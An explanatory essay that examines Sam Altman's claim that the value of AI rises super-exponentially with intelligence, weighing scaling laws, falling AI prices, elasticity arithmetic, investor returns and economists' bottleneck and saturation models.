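# Sam Altman's claim that the value of AI rises super-exponentially with its intelligence

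## What did Altman claim, and how do his three observations fit together?

On 9 February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a short essay on his blog about the economics of artificial intelligence, titled *Three Observations*. He wrote it to explain "the moment we are in" as systems begin to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI). He calls AGI a weakly defined term and takes it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. The observations come early in the essay, and most of the rest is about what would happen to work, science and equality if they continue to hold.

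Altman's first observation is that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The third is that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

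"Linearly increasing" means rising in equal steps. A quantity grows exponentially if each step multiplies it by the same factor, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. It grows super-exponentially if the factor rises with each step, as in 1, 2, 6, 24, where the quantity doubles, then triples, then quadruples. Altman offers no formula, data or derivation to show that the value of AI grows super-exponentially, and he does not define "socioeconomic value". He seems to mean something wider than AI companies' sales, because he compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread through almost the whole economy while few people think about transistor companies. He also has a stake in the claim, since he runs a company that needs investors to keep funding larger models.

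There are measurements for the other two observations, and the logarithmic rule also settles what a "linear" increase in intelligence is.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

The logarithm of a number, in base ten, is the number of tens that one must multiply together to reach it. The logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 1,000 is 3 and that of a million is 6. With I for intelligence, R for resources and k for a constant that Altman leaves open, his rule is

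I ≈ k × log₁₀ R

so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, k, to intelligence. That amount is one step of intelligence. If one step takes a developer's bill from $100 million to $1 billion, the next takes it to $10 billion and the one after that to $100 billion. The resources that Altman has in mind are chiefly data, training compute (the calculation that goes into building a model) and inference compute (the calculation a model uses when it answers). He adds that one can apparently spend arbitrary amounts and get continuous, predictable gains, and he cites the scaling laws as the reason.

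A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. The best-known early example comes from a 2020 OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, whose first author was the physicist Jared Kaplan. Its measure of error is the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts unseen text. Loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that halving the loss therefore takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. By the same formula, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 11%. These numbers come from models far smaller than today's, but the general shape has lasted. Ord also points to OpenAI's chart for its 2024 reasoning model, o1, in which accuracy on a hard school mathematics exam rises in a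 roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute, whether in training or in answering.

The 2020 formula is a power law, which is not quite the same as Altman's logarithm. The two agree exactly if intelligence is defined as minus the logarithm of the loss, because each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount of intelligence. Ord prefers to measure accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. On that scale, the compute required rises as the twentieth power of accuracy, which is extremely steep but less than exponential. The logarithmic rule therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. The claim about value does too, since a curve that is super-exponential on one scale of intelligence may not be on another.

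Developers can also gain a step through better training methods, which reach the same loss with less compute. Ord cites estimates that such improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year while the compute used grew fourfold, so "effective" compute grew twelvefold. He stresses that this doesn't change the shape of the curve. At any given date, the next step still takes ten times the resources of the last, but a year later each step takes about a third as much as it did before.

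This makes a large difference to cost. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs are growing only 3.5-fold a year because chips are also improving. If better methods still cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, effective compute rises about fifteenfold a year. That is about 1.2 tenfold steps a year for 3.5 times the money, so each step costs roughly three times as much as the one before, not ten times. This rough calculation combines estimates from different dates and leaves out the cost of running the models, but it suggests that the logarithmic rule alone overstates how fast costs must rise.

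### The pretraining record that OpenAI published in 2026

Laboratories rarely publish the losses of their best models. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist argued that developers should adopt loss as a common measure for safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). The published losses are from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and repeats this for every token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities.

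OpenAI's test text comes from its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this text and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI links a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. By Raschka's definition, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

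In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year.

That is good evidence that pretraining still produces gains. It is weaker evidence for Altman's rule, which relates intelligence to resources, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka says he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Under a power law, compute that grows at a steady rate lowers the loss by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drop should shrink a little over time. An acceleration of this size needs some other cause, such as a jump in compute or several better methods.

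In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw thinks the break has a mundane cause. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. The break would then be one company catching up with an older trend. Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artefact of measurement. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Nobody can yet tell these explanations apart with data from only 13 models, all from one company. Pachocki focuses on methods, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

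The flat part of the record matters just as much for Altman's essay, because he wrote about continuous and predictable gains in the middle of it. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Models still improved greatly over that period. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all. Kaplan, now chief science officer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was replying to Pachocki and published his own company's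 falling loss curve.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. It is uncertain whether the same holds for the leading closed models. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Altman's "intelligence" is a broader quantity than anything in the scaling laws, and nobody has shown that this broader quantity follows a logarithm with the same regularity.

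### The falling price of a given level of AI

Altman compares his tenfold yearly fall in cost with Moore's law, the rule of thumb for computer chips, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. A doubling every 18 months is a factor of about 1.6 a year, compared with 10 for the fall in AI costs.

Altman's example doesn't fit his own rule well. He writes that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens, a price that *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) also records, and GPT-4o launched at $5, a sixfold drop. The price of output tokens fell fourfold, from $60 to $15. Altman probably meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024. It cost 15 cents for input and 60 cents for output, which is 200 and 100 times cheaper than GPT-4, and his figure lies between those ratios. Even so, a 150-fold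 drop over that period works out at more than fortyfold a year, well above his rule.

The rule has held up better than the example, at least for a buyer who always picks the cheapest model that will do. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare the cost of scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science exam. At the end of January 2025 it was about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's new o3-mini, which they call o3; under 18 months later it was 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under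 fivefold a year two years later.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They also priced whole benchmark runs rather than single tokens, which matters because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. They estimate that about a factor of three came from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware and more competition.

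*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a very different number. Zhu built a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. It tracks list prices across the whole market and adjusts them for capability. On this index, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, hardly faster than Moore's law, and did not fall at all in the last six months of that period. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

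These results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Roodman and Gundlach track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which is close to what Altman described, while Zhu tracks prices across the full range of models on sale. Altman's tenfold figure is therefore a fair summary of the best case but not of the average price. It may also overstate the fall in price for ordinary work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden*.

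The fall in cost also applies only to levels of AI that already exist. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest and best models rose three- to eighteen-fold a year over the same period, because those models are bigger and reason for longer. On the science exam, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on answers.

### How the observations combine

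Taken alone, the logarithmic rule implies steeply diminishing returns, because a developer pays many times more for each equal gain in intelligence. Falling prices partly offset this for users. If a new level of AI costs ten times as much to run as the old one, then at Altman's rate it will cost a year later what the old level cost when it was new, and far more people will be able to afford it.

Falling prices can help or hurt whoever paid to train a model. A model that sells at a premium this year faces rivals at a tenth of the price next year, and total spending on that level of AI falls unless use grows at least tenfold over the same year. Altman writes of "much more use" but gives no figure.

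Neither of the first two observations shows how much a step of intelligence is worth. Each step could cost ten times as much as the last, become cheap within a year, and still add little to human welfare. It would then make sense to stop spending early. Altman's third observation, that value rises super-exponentially with intelligence, is meant to rule this out, and the case for continued investment depends on it.

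A month before Altman, Ord had written that financial returns might scale very well with resources even though technical quality scales poorly, which would explain why a few companies were each investing as much as they could. Altman makes a stronger version of this claim and presents it as an observation. If he is right, whether exponential investment pays off still depends on how much value grows at each step compared with cost, and on how much of that value reaches the investors.

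## When would super-exponential value justify exponential spending?

Altman relates value to intelligence, but investors pay for resources. His logarithmic rule relates intelligence to resources. If C is the resources spent and I counts intelligence in steps that each require ten times the resources, the rule becomes I = log₁₀ C. We can then use it to convert any claim about how value grows with intelligence into one about how value grows with spending.

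Exponential value then takes the form

V = a × 10^(bI) = a × C^b

Here a is the value when C is 1, and b sets the factor by which value rises at each step. The two forms are equal because 10^I is C. The exponent b is the elasticity of value, the percentage by which value rises when resources rise by one percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) equivalently describes an elasticity as the slope of a curve on logarithmic axes. If value rises tenfold at each step, b is 1. If it triples, b is about 0.48.

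When b is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, and spending should stop where the last dollar brings in one dollar. With a = 10 and b = 0.48, spending should stop at about 20. When b is above 1, each extra dollar adds more than the last, so a developer whose next dollar already returns more than a dollar has no reason to stop. Plain exponential value therefore justifies unlimited spending if the factor is above ten, but not if it is below ten.

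A simple formula for super-exponential value is V = a × 10^(kI²), where k sets how quickly the growth factor rises. Its elasticity is 2kI, which rises with each step and eventually passes 1. Value then grows proportionally faster than cost, but it can remain below cost for many more steps. With a = 1 and k = 0.1, the elasticity reaches 1 after five steps, when spending is 100,000 and value is only about 316. Value doesn't catch up with cost until the tenth step, when both are ten billion.

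Some super-exponential curves never justify exponential spending. Suppose value grows by factors of 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, and the factor keeps rising but never reaches 3. This is super-exponential in the sense that the factor grows, yet the elasticity always stays below 0.48. Mathematicians often reserve the word for functions that outgrow every exponential, which would exclude this case, but Altman doesn't say which sense he means.

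*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) reaches a similar condition in a model of AI developers and renewable energy. In the model, a developer pushes to the frontier when the market value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy needed to produce it. The model allows value to accelerate as breakthroughs open up new uses, but that acceleration alone does not determine whether the developer pushes to the frontier.

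### Four steps of cost and value

Suppose that successive levels of AI cost 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The table compares value that triples at each step with accelerating value, which grows by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

| Steps taken | Cost | Added cost | Tripling value | Added value | Accelerating value | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
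| 2 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 900 | 270 | 180 | 640 | 560 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 810 | 540 | 10,240 | 9,600 |

If value triples with each step, only the first step pays. If the growth in value accelerates instead, the first step barely pays, the next two lose 30 and 340, and the fourth gains 600. A developer who stopped after three steps would have spent 1,000 to create 640 in value.

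The early results would not help an investor much. After two steps the accelerating value is still the lower of the two, and in both cases the second step has added 60 in value at a cost of 90. The only sign of acceleration is that one value's growth factor has risen from 2 to 4, and real data on the value of AI are far too noisy for anyone to rely on two such numbers.

Even the fourth step loses money if the developer must train each model from scratch, because it then costs 10,000 instead of 9,000 and adds only 9,600 in value. The fifth step would add far more than it costs, since value would grow by a factor of 32 and add 317,440 for 90,000. But an investor asked to fund the third step has to trust that this later gain will come.

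Investors may not wait that long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million for computing alone, and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut their spending sharply if revenue doesn't follow, which would slow the growth of capabilities.

Value could also accelerate only temporarily. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a user who can't tell which answers to trust adopts an AI system only once it is reliable enough on average. With R as the measure of scale, the benefit is zero up to R = 1 and 1 − 1/R after that. The elasticity is very high just above the threshold but falls below 1 once R passes 2, so an early measurement would overstate later returns. If users know where the system is reliable, they benefit from the start and the threshold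 disappears.

A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, describes a more hopeful kind of threshold, at which a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its author is unsure whether this happens in practice.

### The problem of units

The formulas above count each tenfold increase in resources as an equal step of intelligence, which is only a convention. Relabeling I² as "intelligence" turns the super-exponential formula into an ordinary exponential, and relabeling value itself as "intelligence" turns it into a straight line, though neither changes anything in the world. Hao and Merrill (2026) quote Altman's third observation in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* and remark that it does not seem well-defined.

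The same difficulty affects the two best-known measures of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). On that scale, progress over time looks close to a straight line. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and it rises exponentially. The LessWrong post *General capability* calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis." It adds that if time horizon were the true scale, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined.

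Some relabelling is harmless. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the difficulty scale behind METR's graph is arbitrary "up to affine reparametrization", so its zero and unit can be changed, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An exponential curve stays exponential under those changes, but not if some parts of the scale are stretched more than others. Only the assumptions of the statistical model rule out that kind of stretching.

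*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, also on LessWrong, makes a case for Altman's convention. It argues that test results have their simplest shape when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and that this scale corresponds well to IQ, which people have some intuition for. But IQ has the same weakness. *General capability* observes that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Simplicity is a good reason to adopt a scale, but it doesn't make each step an equal increase in ability.

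Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way around the problem. They examine whether AI could speed up its own development, and they distinguish the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that matters to the economy. For practical purposes, they write, one could define broad capability by its economic value. Under that definition, value is proportional to intelligence, so Altman's third observation is false. The important question, how this capability grows with resources, remains open.

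They also note that the size of an elasticity depends on the scale chosen for capability, while the product of the elasticities around their feedback loop does not. Similarly, multiplying the elasticity of value with respect to intelligence by the elasticity of intelligence with respect to resources cancels out the scale of intelligence. The testable form of Altman's claim is therefore that the elasticity of value with respect to resources rises as resources grow. His conclusion about investment also requires this elasticity to exceed 1 soon enough to matter.

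Such a test doesn't require a scale of intelligence. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), the commenter Ben West considers a worker paid a constant hourly wage. By that measure, an AI system that can do tasks twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, so the improvement can't justify costs that more than double. West finds this simplification implausible, but it shows what a critic or defender of Altman would have to measure.

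### Ord's version of the argument

In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that financial returns might outpace spending. This suggestion relates returns directly to resources, so it does not require a scale of intelligence. In the notation used here, b could be above 1 even though a model's error falls very slowly.

He explains the early enthusiasm for scaling in a similar way. Researchers saw that a big company could still afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before. At the high end, the resulting technology might replace more than half of all human labour. A project with enough money could reach extremely valuable benefits before its funds ran out, even by an inefficient route.

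Ord adds that if each system earned enough to pay for the next training run, the process could continue until it met some other limit, such as power, chips or data. This condition is stricter than requiring an eventual profit. In the accelerating example, the developer has created value of 80 after two steps and needs another 900 for the third, so outsiders have to cover the difference. The industry works in roughly this way at present. Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue.

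Ord treats increasing returns as a possibility, and Altman says he has observed them. Heavy investment by a few companies doesn't establish that Altman is right, because the companies would invest the same way if they wrongly believed that returns were increasing.

OpenAI has come closest to a formula in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post by its finance chief. Friar (2026) writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and reports that compute rose 9.5-fold and revenue tenfold from 2023 to 2025. Taken at face value, that is an elasticity of almost exactly 1. In his thread with Tremlett, Ord doubts that the extra compute caused the extra revenue, and thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. This matters because an elasticity can justify spending only if it measures the effect of the spending.

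### Value to society and returns to investors

Altman's claim concerns socioeconomic value, and investors receive only part of that. The economist William Nordhaus concludes in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American producers captured only "a minuscule fraction" of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of that work, puts innovators' share at about 2.2% of the total surplus.

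If the growth factor in the worked example kept doubling, an investor who received only 2.2% of the accelerating value would lose money on each of the first six steps. The seventh step, at ten million times the original cost, would be the first profitable one.

Nordhaus also calculated that a hypothetical jump in productivity growth in the "new economy" of the late 1990s could justify a $6 trillion rise in the value of its firms if entrepreneurs captured 90% of the surplus. Share values rose by about that much between 1995 and 2000. If entrepreneurs captured much less of the surplus, the shares could have been far too expensive even if the technology was as useful as investors hoped.

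AI seems to follow the older pattern so far, at least among consumers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. They estimate an average value of $124.50 a month, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million users. A later survey for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. For comparison, they cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. The gap is very wide, though the survey answers are hypothetical and the revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, where much of the money may be.

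Competition and falling prices help keep the gap between AI's value and developers' revenue wide. *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026. If developers' share of the value shrinks as models improve, each improvement raises revenue by a smaller percentage than it raises value. Society could then get increasing returns from AI spending while the companies that pay for it get diminishing ones.

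Altman's comparison with the transistor suggests this too, and later in *Three Observations* he suggests that "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" may be a good way to spread the benefits of AI. That would be excellent for users and could give a government reason to pay for larger models, but it gives a shareholder less reason to do so. AI investors may still make money, since a small share of an enormous sum may be plenty. But even if the third observation is true, it cannot support the conclusion about investment without a further claim about who gets paid.

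### Growing investment without super-exponential value

The conclusion might also be right even if the claim about value is wrong. When value triples at each step, the best level of spending in the example is about 20. If better chips and methods let one dollar buy what ten dollars bought before, the best level rises to about 160. If efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate, the best level of spending grows exponentially, even though returns diminish at every date.

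New uses for AI have a similar effect. If they double the value of AI at every level of intelligence, the best level of spending almost quadruples. OpenAI uses this kind of reasoning in its July post. It says that "more work becomes worth doing" when useful intelligence gets cheaper, and it ties investment to evidence of demand such as user growth and business commitments. This is an ordinary commercial argument that doesn't require any claim about how quickly value rises with intelligence.

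Hao and Merrill analyze a more detailed model, in which a single firm with no competitors chooses how large a language model to train and on how much data. Each customer will pay only for a model above some minimum quality, and the price customers will pay rises at most in proportion to quality. Even if price rises in full proportion to quality, their equations imply that revenue grows roughly as the 0.3 power of training compute, well below the threshold of 1. They still find that exponentially growing training budgets could be profitable if hardware or training methods keep improving exponentially and data do not run out.

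How fast the budgets could profitably grow depends on how much more customers will pay for higher quality. Hao and Merrill estimate a limit of about 7.6-fold a year if price rises in proportion to quality, and 4.1-fold if it rises only with the logarithm of quality, which they treat as a reasonable default. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so they conclude that, on the default assumption, developers are expanding too fast.

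That comparison is rough. The limits apply to dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which is within both limits. But these are only upper limits, and Hao and Merrill expect that tighter ones are possible, so a budget growing more slowly than 4.1-fold a year could still be growing too fast. They also rule out by assumption the case closest to Altman's, in which price rises faster than quality, because it contradicts the usual economic rule of diminishing returns.

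The result depends heavily on chips continuing to improve and training data not running out. If chips stopped improving, the limit in the most generous case would fall to about 4.7-fold a year, while fivefold annual growth in compute would require fivefold annual growth in spending. If developers ran out of training data, better chips would reduce the most profitable training budget, because developers would have no reason to train larger models and could train the same ones for less.

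## Why might value rise so steeply, and why do many economists doubt it?

The economists in this section debate whether very capable AI could make the whole economy grow explosively. That question is broader than Altman's claim, and unlike Hao and Merrill, they are not replying to him. Their models are still relevant to his claim because they show how output responds as AI becomes more capable or more plentiful.

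### Thresholds, copies and research

One reason value might rise steeply is that half-finished work is often worth little. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job only 12% of the time, so a person has to check everything. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the job 98% of the time, and an employer might let it work alone.

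Crossing a single threshold isn't enough to keep value accelerating. With the same numbers, cutting the error rate tenfold raises the success rate almost sevenfold the first time, but only 1.2-fold the second time. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* similarly models any one task with an S-shaped curve that climbs as compute grows and then levels off. Total value keeps accelerating only if each step of intelligence opens up new tasks worth far more than the ones before them.

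The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who reviewed drafts of Altman's essay, describes a much larger threshold in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. People divide long projects into pieces that take a day, a week or a quarter. AI that can handle the longest of these pieces might complete a project of any length by doing one piece after another.

Copying could also make AI very valuable. A skilled worker takes decades to raise and train, but a company with one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Barak makes a rough estimate of the effect on the United States, which has about 160 million workers. The estimate uses a standard formula in which output grows as the 0.6 power of labour if capital stays fixed. Ten million AI workers would raise GDP by about 4%, 50 million by 18%, and a doubling of the workforce by about 50%. These gains are large,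 but GDP grows more slowly than the number of workers. Even if machines and buildings doubled along with the workforce, output would only double.

Anything steeper has to come from new ideas, since one discovery can make every worker and machine more productive. If AI also does research, higher output pays for more AI, which finds more ideas, and those ideas raise output again. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lists a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among several works that discuss explosive growth through this feedback loop.

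The loop might be tightest inside AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that with a fixed number of human researchers and chips, AI progress could keep accelerating only if AI both took over a growing share of research tasks and did more research with each unit of compute. Efficiency gains alone would leave progress limited by the tasks humans still had to do, while taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient would mean dividing the same compute among all of them.

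In Tadepalli's model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both efficiency and the maximum amount of research that the remaining human tasks would allow. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for that limit, but both ranges extend well below one. Progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could also be a bottleneck.

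AI that improves AI would mostly change Altman's first observation, because developers would get more intelligence from the same resources. It would make each step of intelligence more valuable only if smarter AI also made useful discoveries in other fields, such as medicine and energy.

### Bottlenecks

The main objection to a steep rise in value also relies on jobs with many steps. If AI does most of the steps almost instantly and people still do the rest, the speed of the whole job depends on how fast the people work. Economists call the steps complements and the human ones a bottleneck.

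Barak sets out a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, which concerns research and development. A share ρ of the tasks can't be automated, and AI is λ times as productive as a person in the others. Overall productivity, relative to people working alone, is then

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

If a project needs ten hours of human work and AI can't do two of them, ρ, the share AI can't do, is 0.2. If AI does the other eight hours' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 hours, and productivity rises 3.6-fold. If AI is a thousand times as fast, productivity rises almost 5-fold. It can't rise more than that, however large the speedup λ, because the two human hours remain. In general, the limit is 1/ρ.

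Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks "weak links". Their formula includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of GDP free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Benjamin Jones's formula corresponds to σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which implies tighter bottlenecks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti put the gain from unlimited cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP, at 18%. That modest result depends heavily on σ. The gain would be 50% at σ = 0.5, while output would more than triple at 0.75 and have no upper limit at 1.

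History gives some support to the economists' doubts. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to a Charles Jones essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since 1870. This shows that an input can become vastly more abundant without making the economy grow any faster. Computers may still have added a lot, since growth might have slowed without them.

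*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a Brookings working paper by neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu, places the bottleneck in the physical world. It separates intelligence tasks, which someone could do remotely, from physical tasks, which require a body or someone's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they require a lot of thought. The paper challenges the idea of a "singularity", in which AI brings runaway growth, and mentions Altman only for his comments about the end of human work.

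With P for physical output and Q for the output of intelligence tasks, total output in their baseline is

Y = [0.2 × P^(−2/3) + 0.8 × Q^(−2/3)]^(−3/2)

The exponents follow from σ = 0.6, and 0.2 is the weight on physical production. As Q grows, its term shrinks towards zero and Y approaches about 11 times P. Near that limit, more intelligence adds almost nothing unless physical production grows too. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation".

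They treat AI capital as effective compute, so a tenfold increase in it is roughly one step of intelligence in Altman's sense. Once AI does all the intelligence tasks, Q equals AI capital raised to the power 0.94. At their baseline values, the next tenfold increase in AI capital multiplies output by 2.2, the one after by 1.3 and the third by 1.07. No amount of AI can raise output more than about 3.2-fold from that starting point. The growth factor shrinks at every step, whereas super-exponential value would require it to rise.

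Their simulations mainly concern wages. In one, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while AI capital doubles every six months, and wages rise quickly before levelling off. In another, AI capital grows more slowly, but virtual services can replace physical ones fairly easily (σ is 1.33). Wages fall during automation but later rise without limit, because the ceiling exists only when σ is below 1.

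Nobody has directly measured σ between physical and intelligence tasks. Kording and Marinescu take their value of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, and they chose the weight of 0.2 for illustration. So the saturation follows from assuming that physical and intelligence tasks are complements, and the exact height of the ceiling means little.

The ceiling also holds only if physical production stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu defend this assumption by pointing out that the price of the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in 30 years, while the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. A reader of Kording's *Intelligence saturation*, a plain-language version of the paper, objects that robots may be limited mainly by their intelligence, not their hardware. If so, smarter AI would raise P and lift the ceiling, though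 someone would still have to build the robots.

### When AI removes the bottlenecks

The ceiling of 1/ρ rises as ρ falls. In Benjamin Jones's model, very large gains require both a falling ρ and a rising λ, and Barak argues that AI progress could bring both. Past growth suggests that ρ matters more. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even though the machines kept improving.

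Whether value then rises super-exponentially depends on how ρ falls. The table shows three possibilities, all starting with people doing 80% of the work.

| Steps of intelligence | ρ halves | Ceiling | ρ falls by 20 points | Ceiling | ρ approaches 20% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.25 | 80% | 1.25 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 60% | 1.67 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 | 40% | 2.5 | 35% | 2.9 |
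| 3 | 10% | 10 | 20% | 5 | 27.5% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5% | 20 | 0% | none | 23.75% | 4.2 |

If ρ halves at each step, the ceiling doubles each time, which is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling rises super-exponentially only if ρ falls by a growing factor. That happens when AI takes over the same number of percentage points at each step, because 20 points are a quarter of what remains when 80% is left and all of it when 20% is left. If some tasks always need people, the ceiling's growth eventually slows and stops.

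Barak's own reasoning leads to exponential growth. He assumes that the share of tasks that take a person longer than some time T is proportional to 1/T. Each doubling of METR's time horizon then halves ρ, the share of tasks AI can't do. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI goes from doing half of an industry's tasks to doing 97% of them in two years. Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive, partly because it ignores how slowly businesses adopt new technology. Yet even under this assumption, value grows by a constant factor at each step if resources also grow at a steady rate. Altman's curve would require the horizon to grow by a larger factor with each step, or AI to take over the hardest tasks faster than the easy ones.

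Value must also rise faster than cost, which by the earlier condition means rising more than tenfold at each step. In Benjamin Jones's model, ρ would have to fall more than tenfold each time resources rise tenfold. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ, it would have to fall more than 200-fold.

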